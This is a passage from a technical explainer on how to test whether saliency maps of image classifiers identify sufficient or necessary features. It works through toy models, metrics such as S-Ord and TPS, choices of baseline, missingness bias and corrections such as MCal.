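The printed formula gives these two maps −2.25 and −3.75, so the better order still scores higher. Subtracting f(x) instead of f(x_b) never changes a ranking, because it shifts every map's score for the same picture by the same amount. The choice of cap can change a ranking. Suppose a third map has the order b, a, c, d and wrongly gives d a small positive score. Its outputs are 0, 3, 8, 10 and 8. Its S-Ord as described is 5.4, higher than the correct map's 5.25, but its S-Ord as printed is −2.6, lower than the correct map's −2.25.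 Anyone who reuses S-Ord should therefore say which cap they used.

A map with a wrong sign and a wrong order can score higher than a correct one because each map's average runs over its own positive features. The third map has five points on its curve, and the extra one lies at the cap, which raises its average.

The effect can be large when there are many pixels. For example, a model's output might rise by 0.1 for each of ten pixels and not depend on the other 90. A map that marks only those ten as positive has an S-Ord of 0.5. If another map ranks the same ten first, in the same order, but also gives the other 90 a tiny positive score, its curve reaches 1 after ten steps and stays there for 90 more, which gives an S-Ord of about 0.95.

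A simple fix is to give every map the same number of steps and hold a shorter curve at its last value, which puts both maps at 0.95. The "keep positive" measure of Lundberg and colleagues already works this way. LeRF and insertion curves don't have the problem because they cover every feature regardless of sign.

### Equal shares of attribution

LeRF, insertion and S-Ord use the attribution scores only to sort the features. For their test, Samek and colleagues define a heatmap as an ordered set of locations. Sorting discards the relative sizes of the scores, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with the model f = 2a + b, where both inputs are 1. Any method that scores a above b gives the same order, and so the same S-Ord, even if it scores a nine times as high as b. A ratio close to 2:1 would be more reasonable, since a contributes 2 to the output and b contributes 1.

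The missing property is called proportionality. For sufficiency, it requires that any two sets of features with equal shares of the total positive attribution restore equal amounts of output. To test this for a share k, the tester restores features from the top of the ranking until they hold a share k of the total, and records the output. The tester then starts again from the baseline and restores features from the bottom of the positive ranking until they hold the same share. The error at k is the absolute difference between the two outputs, and a perfectly proportional map would have no error at any k.

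Total Proportionality for Sufficiency (TPS) collects these errors over all shares:

TPS = (1 / (r′ × f(x))) × ∫ |top-first output at k − bottom-first output at k| dk, for k from 0 to 1

The integral is the area between two curves, and dividing it by f(x) expresses that area relative to the original output. A lower TPS is better. The horizontal axis for TPS is the share of attribution, whereas in S-Ord it is the share of pixels.

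To compute the TPS for 2a + b, let a and b be regions with the same large number of pixels, so that each can be restored gradually. Suppose a map assigns a total score of 9 to region a and 1 to region b. At k = 0.1, the bottom-first curve has restored all of b, for an output of 1, while the top-first curve has restored only a ninth of a, for an output of 0.22. The gap stays at 0.78 until k = 0.9 and then closes. The area between the curves is 0.7, and dividing it by the original output of 3 gives a TPS of 0.23.

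| Total score for a | Total score for b | S-Ord | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.33 |

The first two maps have the same S-Ord, and only TPS shows that the second exaggerates a. The third map has the wrong order and scores worse on both.

The factor r′ penalizes maps whose positive features don't fully restore the output. It is the output with all positive features restored, divided by f(x), and it cannot exceed 1. If the positive pixels restore only 40% of the original output, r′ is 0.4, and a TPS that would have been 0.2 becomes 0.5.

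But the penalty divides the area between the curves, so it has no effect when that area is zero. Suppose a map marks only region b as positive and gives each of its pixels the same score. Each pixel of b also has the same effect, so the two curves coincide and TPS is a perfect 0, although the marked pixels restore only a third of the output. A map that gives every pixel in the picture the same score, with ties broken at random, would also have a TPS close to 0, because both curves then come from restoring random sets of pixels of the same size. A low TPS is therefore of little use without a high S-Ord, and Wang and colleagues do present proportionality as a refinement of the ordering measures.

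Proportionality is related to Sensitivity-n, an earlier condition defined by Ancona and colleagues. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the attribution scores add up to the change in output when those features are removed. When n is the total number of features, this is what they call completeness, which Integrated Gradients guarantees. They prove that none of the methods they studied can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot capture how features interact.

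They therefore measured how closely a method came to it by drawing 100 random sets of n features for each n and computing the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output. Wang and colleagues object that random sets lose the information in the ranking. TPS always takes its sets from the top or the bottom of the order and matches them by share of attribution, whatever the number of pixels. But because TPS compares only two sets at each k, it could miss a map that is badly out of proportion in the middle of its ranking if the errors cancel out in both curves.

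In an experiment on 9,600 ImageNet pictures, Wang and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did well on ordering (S-Ord) but poorly on proportionality (TPS). This did not surprise them, because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the picture, and nothing in that step guarantees that each pixel's score is proportional to its effect.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the photograph of the dog and the woman. Because Grad-CAM has a good S-Ord, they take the area its heatmap highlights for "dog" to be sufficient, and conclude that the model can recognise the dog without the woman. Because its TPS is poor, they advise against reading the hotter parts of that area as much more sufficient than the cooler ones. This applies an average over thousands of pictures to a single one. Running the model on only the highlighted area of this photograph would test the conclusion directly.

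## How does this differ from testing whether features are necessary?

Most published checks of saliency maps are necessity tests, which measure whether the class score falls when the highlighted features are removed. A map can do well on a necessity test but badly on a sufficiency test, and models with only two or three inputs are enough to show why.

### Removing the highest scores first

The usual necessity test has several names, including MoRF and deletion. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) calls it pixel-flipping. It removes features in the opposite order to LeRF, starting with the highest-ranked. A smaller area under the curve means a better map, because the class score fell early. Samek and colleagues instead report the area over the curve, which is the average fall in the class score, so a larger value is better.

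Wang and colleagues pair S-Ord with a necessity score called necessity ordering, or N-Ord. The tester removes only the positively attributed features, starting with the highest attribution, and subtracts the baseline image's class score from the class score after each removal. N-Ord is the average of these differences, with negative ones set to zero, and a lower value is better.

### When either of two inputs is enough

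Wang and colleagues use a toy model to argue that removal tests alone can mislead. The model returns max(x1, x2), the larger of its first two inputs, and ignores a third input, x3. All three inputs are 1, so the output is 1, and removing an input means setting it to 0. Either x1 or x2 alone keeps the output at 1, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

Three imaginary saliency methods, A1, A2 and A3, score the inputs. The table shows the model's output at each step, along with the inputs the tester has removed or restored so far.

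| Step | A1: scores 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | A2: scores 2/3, 0, 1/3 | A3: scores 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove one | x3: 1 | x1: 1 | x1: 1 |
| Remove two | x3, x2: 1 | x1, x3: 1 | x1, x2: 0 |
| Remove all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore one | x3: 0 | x1: 1 | x1: 1 |
| Restore two | x3, x2: 1 | x1, x3: 1 | x1, x2: 1 |
| Restore all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

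A1 is the worst map, since it gives its highest score to x3, the input the model ignores. A2 puts x1 first but ranks x3 above x2. Removal still scores A1 and A2 the same, because the output stays at 1 until the last input is removed. Restoration separates them, because restoring A2's top input, x1, brings the output back at once, while restoring A1's top input, x3, does nothing.

Restoration is also incomplete, because it ties A2 and A3. The output has already recovered once x1 is restored, so the order of the other two inputs no longer matters. Both tests are needed to rank A3 first, A2 second and A1 last.

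The paper contradicts itself about this example. The text says removal gives A1 and A2 the same result, but the figure caption says the curves of A2 and A3 overlap. The calculation above agrees with the text. The caption would be correct for restoration.

With N-Ord and S-Ord, A1 and A2 no longer tie, because A1 does better than A2 on necessity but worse on sufficiency. Both scores use only positively attributed features, and A2 gives x2 a score of 0, so the tester never removes x2 and the output never falls. N-Ord, where lower is better, is 0.75 for A1, 1 for A2 and 0.67 for A3. S-Ord, where higher is better, is 0.5 for A1 and 0.67 for both A2 and A3, computed as the text describes it.

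Experiments on monarch butterflies have the same structure. Butterflies without antennae could no longer navigate, but those with one antenna, left or right, still steered correctly by the sun. Either antenna is sufficient, so a biologist who removed only the left one would have found no effect on navigation.

### When both inputs are needed

If the model instead returns min(x1, x2), the smaller of the two inputs, and everything else stays the same, then x1 and x2 are each necessary because removing either one drops the output to 0. Neither is sufficient alone.

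| Method | Output after removing 0, 1, 2, 3 inputs | Output after restoring 0, 1, 2, 3 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| A2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| A3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

A1 and A2 now get the same result when features are restored but different results when they are removed. Sufficiency tests alone would give no reason here to prefer A2 to A1, although A1 still gives its highest score to the ignored input.

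The max and min models can have identical heatmaps. Both models treat x1 and x2 alike, so a method that also treats them alike, gives x3 a score of 0 and has scores that add up to the output must give 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for both. Tests on x1 can distinguish the models. Keeping only x1 gives an output of 1 for max and 0 for min, and so does removing only x1.

### Keeping a set means removing the rest

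Keeping the features in S and removing all the others produces exactly the same input as removing the complement of S, which is everything outside it. Sridhar and colleagues make this explicit when they define an input with its top k features selected as the input with its other n − k features removed. One run of the model therefore serves two tests:

f(x) − f(x keeping S) = f(x) − f(x without the rest)

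Keeping only S means removing every other feature, so the sufficiency drop of S equals the necessity drop of the rest. If the drop is small, the model can do without everything outside S. Testing whether it can also do without S requires another run with S removed.

The same reasoning applies to whole curves, because LeRF and insertion visit the same inputs in opposite order. Removing the most relevant features first and adding the least relevant first are paired in the same way. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) reports that, in experiments on film reviews, the areas under the curves for removing and adding words were identical for methods that give each feature one score. The only difference is that a large area is better in one case and a small area in the other.

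*A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) goes further and treats insertion and deletion as complementary perspectives on the same causal attribution. But as *RISE* defines them, insertion adds the highest-scored features first and deletion removes them first, so the two tests run the model on different inputs. With the ranking of A2, the model receives only x1 in the first step of insertion, and x2 and x3 in the first step of deletion. The max example depends on this difference.

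The identity also limits how necessary a feature outside S can be. If restoring a feature never lowers the class score, removing one feature outside S lowers the score by at most the sufficiency drop of S, which is the drop from removing all such features. For example, if a model's confidence that a picture shows a dog is 0.95 for the whole picture and 0.90 for the head alone, removing the body can lower its confidence by at most 0.05.

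Some published interpretations of heatmaps conflict with this limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that in a picture of an English springer, the dog's body is necessary and its head is sufficient. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024), whose method *SUNY* draws separate heatmaps for necessity and sufficiency, conclude that a gull's bottom wing is necessary and its head is sufficient. In the strict logical sense, each pair of claims is contradictory, because a picture without the body or the wing can still contain the supposedly sufficient head.

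Both claims could be true to a degree if the head alone preserves more of the score than any other region does, and removing the wing lowers the score more than removing any other region. They could also both be true if something else in the picture lowers the class score. For f = a + b − c with all inputs at 1, keeping only a leaves the output at 1, but removing only b lowers it to 0 because c still subtracts 1. Running the model on the head alone and on the picture without the wing would show how far each claim is true.

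### When the two tests agree

The gap between the tests has an exact size. Let r be the baseline input, and define

gain(S) = f(x keeping S) − f(r)

loss(S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

The gain is what S adds to the baseline, and the loss is what its removal takes away from the full input. Subtracting one from the other gives

loss(S) − gain(S) = f(x) − f(x keeping S) − f(x without S) + f(r)

The right side measures the interaction between S and the other features. If the model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, this interaction is zero for every S, so gain and loss are equal and the two tests rank any two sets in the same order.

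| Model | Set S | Gain | Loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 2b − c | a | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| max(x1, x2) | x1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| min(x1, x2) | x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(x1, x2) | x1, x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Redundant features make the interaction negative, so each one looks more sufficient than necessary. Features that work only together make it positive. The last row shows that the tests can also agree on a model that isn't additive if S contains all the inputs that depend on each other.

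Softmax can create an interaction between features whose effects on the logit are additive. Suppose a two-class model recognises a duck from two regions of a picture, and each region adds 2 to the duck's logit while the rival's stays at 0. Each region then has a gain and a loss of 2 in the logit. If the duck's logit starts at 0, the confidence is 0.50 with neither region, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so each region has a gain of 0.38 and a loss of only 0.10. If the duck's logit starts at −4 instead, the confidence goes from 0.02 to 0.12 to 0.50, and the gain and loss swap. A tester who records probabilities may therefore find features sufficient in confident predictions and necessary in doubtful ones, even if the features contribute the same amount to the logit in both.

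### Which saliency methods do well on each test

Wang and colleagues scored the maps from their 9,600-image experiment on VGG16 for both necessity and sufficiency, using measures of ordering and proportionality. Grad-CAM did well on sufficiency ordering (S-Ord). DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input, did relatively well on necessity ordering (N-Ord). On proportionality, three gradient-based methods were slightly better for necessity, and two others, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and Guided Backpropagation, were slightly better for sufficiency. No method was clearly best on all four measures.

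The comparison supports only a loose ranking, because Wang and colleagues present it as box plots for a single network and describe most of the differences as relative or slight. Like S-Ord, N-Ord favours maps that mark many irrelevant pixels as weakly positive. Wang and colleagues also caution that they tested only one of LRP's several rules, and they do not endorse Guided Backpropagation because earlier work found that it does poorly in a check of whether maps depend on the model.

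They conclude that necessity and sufficiency are "generally mutually exclusive", which is too strong, because the set of x1 and x2 is both necessary and sufficient in the max model and in the min model. Results from Xuan and colleagues also suggest that one map can do well on both tests. They build their maps from the network's own pattern detectors. They measure a detector's necessity by the share of confidence lost when they hide the region it marks, and its sufficiency by the share retained when they show only that region. The table gives their deletion and insertion areas for VGG16 on ImageNet, along with those for Score-CAM, an earlier method.

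| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SUNY, necessity only | 0.1057 | 0.6038 |
| SUNY, sufficiency only | 0.1144 | 0.6389 |
| SUNY, both | 0.1005 | 0.6468 |
| Score-CAM | 0.1070 | 0.6382 |

In all six combinations of network and dataset tested, the necessity map did better on deletion than the sufficiency map and worse on insertion, as one would expect if the tests measure different things. But the map that used both properties beat each specialised map at its own test in all six. In four of the six combinations, one of the seven older methods had both the best deletion and the best insertion score, though it was not the same method each time. The finding that no method is best everywhere may therefore hold better than the claim that the two properties exclude each other.

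Separate sufficiency and necessity maps can still be informative. Xuan and colleagues explained a classifier's predictions for two species of kingfisher. The sufficiency maps highlighted heads and necks, which the two species share, and the necessity maps highlighted the bellies, which are belted in one species and red in the other. One misclassified bird had a clearly visible red belly, like the species the model predicted. The heads help to explain why the model always got the family right, but they can hardly be enough to tell the two species apart.

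### Why the rankings disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from how testers remove pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, point out that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, if a model has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good map highlights the object, and the tester blacks out the side it is on. A classifier retrained on these pictures can read the answer from the position of the black patch, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a bad necessity score. Rong and colleagues designed a way of filling in pixels that hides the shape, and report that the MoRF and LeRF rankings of saliency methods then became much more consistent.

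*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) argues that some disagreement between the two tests is inherent, because features share information. It compares two maps of a ship. One spreads its high scores thinly over the picture, and the other covers the ship's important areas completely. Removing the pixels highlighted by the first map does little damage, because their neighbours carry the same information, whereas removing those highlighted by the second erases the ship's outline. Keeping only the highlighted pixels favours the first map, because it retains a little of everything, including the sky.

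The max example supports this reply, since no patch in it has a shape that could reveal any information. The paper's experiments on handwritten digits also support it. They divide each picture into 49 blocks. Each saliency method chooses some of the blocks, a network trained to fill in missing blocks supplies the rest, and the tester records how often the original classifier is right.

| Method and number of blocks chosen | Accuracy from the chosen blocks | Accuracy from the other blocks |
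|---|---|---|
| Real-X, 4 blocks | 80.7% | 88.8% |
| Real-X, 24 blocks | 89.0% | 72.8% |
| Guided Feature Inversion, 24 blocks | 87.4% | 59.4% |

Four chosen blocks are nearly enough for the classifier, but so are the other 45. With 24 blocks, Real-X is slightly better on sufficiency and Guided Feature Inversion is much better on necessity. The paper's explanation is that Real-X optimises only the accuracy of the chosen part, so it gains little from refining a choice that already contains enough information. A trained network fills in the gaps, so the percentages also depend on how well it can reconstruct a digit. The paper calls one method better only if it is at least as good on both accuracies without using more or larger blocks. Otherwise it treats the two as incomparable.

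*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) ranked eight saliency methods using the filling method of Rong and colleagues, which removes the shape of the mask as a clue. The rankings still varied between models and datasets.

A high necessity score can also come from pixels that are easy to disrupt. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) removed pixels from photographs in order of their scores and painted over the gaps. With Integrated Gradients scores, the class score fell fastest at first, and then the curve levelled off. In a picture of a Greater Swiss mountain dog, removing 10% of the pixels destroyed most of the class score, although the dog looked almost unchanged. The review compares such pictures to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network. The prediction depended on the removed pixels in a sense, but they may not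 have carried much evidence for a dog. Keeping only those pixels would test whether they did.

Features also rank differently by necessity and by sufficiency in current language models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked eight model configurations from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to choose a financial adviser for each of 100 invented clients and to name the three client features that mattered most. To measure necessity, they changed one feature to a very different value and counted how often the choice changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept that feature, marked the other 17 as unknown, and counted how often the choice stayed the same. For the three named features, the rankings by necessity and by sufficiency had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. In a second task, rating the risk of a prompt, the correlations ranged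 from 0.38 to 0.87.

Some of that gap may arise because replacing a value with its opposite is a different intervention from marking it unknown. A rank correlation over three items is also coarse. But a financial goal could easily be enough on its own to point to one adviser while several other features point to the same one, as in the max model.

### The pole under a stop sign

The tests can disagree, so the analyst has to decide which one matters. Wang and colleagues give the example of a stop-sign detector that may have learned to rely on the sign's pole. If the pole is necessary, the model will miss signs that are not on poles, and if the pole is sufficient, the model may report signs where there are only poles. They consider missed signs more dangerous, so they recommend choosing saliency methods that do well on necessity.

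The link between the two properties and the two kinds of error holds in a simple model with two features, a sign and a pole. The table starts from a photograph that contains both.

| The model detects a stop sign if it sees | Remove the pole | Show only the pole | Misses signs without poles? | Reports bare poles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign and pole | no detection | no detection | yes | no |
| sign or pole | detection | detection | no | yes |
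| pole | no detection | detection | yes | yes |
| sign | detection | no detection | no | no |

The model's output with the pole removed predicts its missed signs, and its output on the pole alone predicts its false alarms. It takes both results to identify the model.

The advice to choose a saliency method by its average necessity score is weaker. A good N-Ord over thousands of pictures means the method tends to rank necessary pixels first, but it doesn't show how this detector responds when the pole is gone. The analyst can test that directly by removing the pole. The result would still hold only for that photograph and that baseline, since a picture with a black strip in place of the pole looks different from one with the sign on a wall.

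A sufficiency test can also detect the more dangerous error, a missed sign, if the analyst applies it to the sign instead of the pole. If the model still detects a stop sign when it sees only the red octagon, it doesn't need the pole or the rest of the scene. This is a stricter check for missed signs than removing the pole, because it would also reveal a model that relies on the road or a nearby junction. Which error is more dangerous depends on the application, since a car that brakes suddenly for a bare pole on a fast road can also cause an accident.

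### Choosing a test by its use

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency can contradict comprehensiveness, the drop measured in the necessity test. The paper calls two criteria "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model and input, there is a pair of explanations that the two criteria rank in strictly opposite orders.

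The proof is an example with four features, where the score is 20 when all are present and 0 when none is. Each explanation selects two features. The scores with and without each pair follow from the reported sufficiency and comprehensiveness values.

| Selected features | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
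| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 19 | 14 |

The first pair does better on sufficiency (13 against 14), but the second does better on comprehensiveness (19 against 15). Adding a feature never lowers the score in this model, so evidence against the class does not cause the reversal. The reversal comes from the interaction between each pair and the other features, which is 8 for the first pair and 13 for the second. This difference of 5 outweighs the first pair's lead of 1 in gain. The last two rows also show the complement identity, since each pair is the other's complement and their two values swap places.

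Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, far more than removing any other single feature. The third explanation, which ranks features by these single removals, selects features 1 and 2 and does worst on both tests. Measuring features one at a time can therefore miss the best set under either definition, though the example doesn't show how often this happens in real models.

Shanklin and colleagues do not regard either test as the one correct measure. An explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but highlighting a set of features can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. In their view, the tester has to justify the choice of test by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

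They apply this to credit decisions in the United States, where lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. A common way of dividing joint effects gives 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit history alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

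Sufficiency and necessity tests on whole notices disagree in the same way:

| Reasons in the notice | Increase in log-odds from these alone | Fall if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments, short history | 3 | 7 |

The first notice is better on sufficiency and the second on necessity. The second is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix, while a regulator who wants to check that the stated reasons alone could have led to the refusal might prefer the first.

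Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a general rule for such notices. If a lender applied one penalty for having either or both of two problems, correcting one would not remove the penalty for an applicant with both, and a test that corrected one factor at a time would attribute the penalty to neither. They think the purpose of a notice gives reasons for and against each way of treating joint effects, and that a lender should have to defend the one it uses.

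## What should replace the features that are removed?

A sufficiency test replaces most of the input. If it keeps the top 15% of the pixels, the other 85% are replacement values, and the network has probably never seen such an image in training, a mismatch called distribution shift. The class score may then be low because the kept pixels hold too little evidence or because the network doesn't work well on images with so many replaced pixels.

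Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the replacement can affect accuracy. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where it classified 76.68% of the test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held enough information to classify most of the photographs correctly, but a sufficiency test on the original network would have rated them insufficient because that network couldn't use the information.

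The opposite error occurs when the replacement itself carries evidence for the class, so the score stays high even though the kept pixels contain little of it.

### Black, mean and blurred pixels

Removing a pixel that already has the baseline value changes nothing. For example, if a photograph shows a perfectly black cat on a white background and the baseline is black, removing the cat's pixels leaves the image unchanged.

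| Pixels kept | Baseline | What the network receives | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | black | the original photograph | the background is sufficient |
| Cat | black | an entirely black picture | the cat is not sufficient |
| Background | white | an entirely white picture | the background is not sufficient |
| Cat | white | the original photograph | the cat is sufficient |

With a black baseline, the test reverses the right answer because a black cat is still visible after its pixels are "removed". Integrated Gradients has the same problem when it starts from a black image. It multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so every pixel of the cat gets a score of zero. The map and the test would then agree on the wrong answer. This matters in practice for medical images, since brain scans have large black areas. In the experiments of Sridhar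 and colleagues, patches that were already black could be chosen for removal and still counted as removed.

The mean colour is less extreme, but it isn't neutral either. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) points out that ResNet-50 has internal constant terms that can produce activations even when every input is zero. Using a separate mean for each region is worse, because it preserves the region's colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden segments and found that a segment's own mean colour hid less from the classifier than any single colour did. The gap grew as the segments became smaller, because small segments are already nearly uniform.

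Blurring keeps even more information about the removed features. Samek and colleagues used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and *RISE* used one of 5. Brunke and colleagues found that a model can still give the target class a probability far above zero on a picture blurred this weakly, so they used 10 pixels, which brought the probability close to zero. Blur also breaks Covert and colleagues' condition that the result may depend only on the kept features, because the blurred areas still depend on the removed pixels.

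Random colours don't depend on the removed pixels, but they change from run to run, so a comparison is harder to reproduce unless the tester averages over many draws.

The choice of replacement can change which saliency method scores better. Brunke and colleagues compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map on a picture of a flamingo. When they removed the top-scored pixels first, Grad-CAM did better with the mean colour as the replacement and RISE did better with a strong blur. With the blur, Grad-CAM did better when they removed the lowest-scored pixels first. They conclude that current perturbation methods "should not be used in practice", which goes further than their evidence, because they show individual pictures where the result flips but not how often it flips across a dataset.

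### Sampled and painted replacements

Instead of a fixed value, the tester can use values that occur in real data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three ways to define the model's output on a kept set S:

- Single reference: replace the other features with one fixed baseline.
- Marginal: draw the other features from the data, whatever the kept features are, and average the outputs.
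- Conditional: draw the other features only from cases that match the kept features, and average the outputs.

The marginal and conditional outputs agree in general only when the features are independent. Neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, so the difference matters for images. Suppose two features x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and each is 1 half of the time. The model outputs x2 and ignores x1. For an input where both are 1, the tester keeps only x1. The average output is then 0.5 if x2 is drawn from its marginal distribution and 1 if it is drawn conditional on x1 = 1.

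| Replacement for x2 | Output with only x1 kept |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 0 |
| Marginal draw | 0.5 on average |
| Conditional draw | 1 |

Under the conditional test, x1 counts as sufficient even though the model never uses it, because x1 determines the value that replaces the removed feature. The fixed baseline avoids this mistake but creates an input, (1, 0), that never occurs in the data. A tester has to choose between an unrealistic input and one in which the kept features partly determine the replacement values.

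Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, can apply the conditional approach to photographs by filling a hidden region to fit its surroundings. *IBO* (2024) uses one to fill gaps in microscope images of tissue for cancer diagnosis. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion and finds that the resulting ranking of saliency methods differs considerably from the rankings from older tests, especially for convolutional networks. Its test also scores saliency methods further above randomly chosen pixels than the older tests do, which suggests that realistic fillings add less noise to the results.

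If the tester keeps only a dog's head, a generator may fill in the body based on its training. A high score then shows that the head and the generated body together are enough for the classifier.

Natural content does not by itself make a good replacement. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) removed random regions from pictures and measured how much confidence the network kept in its original class. Filling the gaps with patches from other training photographs lowered the confidence steeply, which they think happened because the new content contradicted the old. Filling them with a diffusion model preserved the most confidence.

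The size of the removed regions also matters. Fixed colours and patches from other photographs preserved more confidence when a few large regions were removed, and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels worked better when many small ones were removed. The choice of replacement had the largest effect, more than twice that of the number of regions and about three times that of the choice of network.

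### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the errors that replacement values cause "missingness bias". In their example, ResNet-50 classified a picture of a flatworm correctly, but after they blacked out square patches, it labelled the picture a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. This happened whether they removed the most salient patches, the least salient ones or random ones. A photograph with scattered black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the mask.

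In a test on ImageNet, blacking out more patches of 16 by 16 pixels concentrated ResNet-50's predictions in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of each picture was blacked out, most of the predictions had little to do with the picture. The predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, which is the order a sufficiency test uses. A good saliency map would therefore have scored badly on that test because of how the model responds to black patches.

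The problem was much smaller for a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and processes them as separate tokens. Jain and colleagues could leave out the tokens for the removed patches, so they didn't need to replace anything. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class.

They also showed how the bias affects comparisons between maps. LIME is a saliency method that hides random groups of patches and estimates each patch's effect from the changes in output. For each of the two networks, they compared its own LIME map, the map of the same network trained with a different random seed, the map of the other type of network, and a random map. Removing the top-scored patches changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate for all four maps, so the test could not be used to distinguish a real map from a random one. For the transformer, its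 own map performed clearly best.

Later work by Blücher and colleagues qualifies this result. A ResNet-50 trained with heavy image alterations still recognised the class confidently when mean-coloured patches covered much of the picture, while the standard ResNet-50, which has the same architecture, lost confidence rapidly. Missingness bias therefore depends on a network's training as well as its design, and a person can't tell by looking at a masked picture whether a network will handle it.

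### Correcting the model's output

A brain scan in Sridhar and colleagues' 2026 paper shows how the bias ruins a sufficiency test. A transformer correctly classified the scan as showing a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant areas, it switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Their method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits:

corrected logits = W × logits + b

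For a model with m classes, W is an m by m table of weights and b is a list of m constants. The method fits them on pairs of full inputs and randomly masked copies, adjusting W and b so that the corrected output on the masked copy matches the class the model predicted for the full input. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. W and b contain 20 numbers in total for a model with four classes but 1,001,000 for one with 1,000 classes, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a simplified W when there are many classes.

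Suppose the network's logits for tumour and healthy are 3 and 1 on the full scan, which gives a tumour confidence of 0.88. With only the tumour visible, they are 1.5 and 2.5, which gives a confidence of 0.27. The sufficiency value is 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61, which makes the saliency map look bad. If masking shifts the logits this way on most scans, the method learns to add 1.5 to tumour and subtract 1.5 from healthy. This correction returns the confidence to 0.88 and lowers the sufficiency value to 0.

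Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of removed features, because the size of the shift depends on how much of the input is missing. They measured missingness bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class frequencies on masked and full inputs. It is zero when the model predicts each class as often on masked inputs as on full ones, and a shift from an even split to 78% healthy and 22% tumour gives about 0.17. The correction reduced the bias from 0.17 to 0.009 on one of their three image datasets and from 0.10 to 0.00002 on one of their three tabular datasets. Retraining the model on masked inputs left a bias between 0.0056 and 0.0066 on all three tabular datasets, but it did best on the brain scans, with 0.0007.

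The comparison favours MCal somewhat, because its figures average over separate corrections for each share of removed features, while retraining produced one model for all shares. A single MCal correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining. The bias measure also compares only class frequencies, so it would be zero if masking made a model call every tumour healthy and every healthy scan a tumour, and the two groups were equally large. Accuracy on masked inputs would be low in that case, and Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal improved this accuracy at every level of masking.

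They also compared sufficiency values on the brain scans for LIME and SHAP, another method that estimates scores by hiding features. Both methods had lower, and therefore better, sufficiency on the corrected model. But the correction is fitted to make masked outputs match the original prediction, which is close to what sufficiency measures. Part of the gain could therefore come from the corrected model being more confident on any masked scan, even when the map is poor. Scoring a random map on the corrected model would show how much of the gain comes from this.

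### Retraining with the features removed

Hooker and colleagues dealt with distribution shift by training new networks on altered pictures. Their method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test picture.
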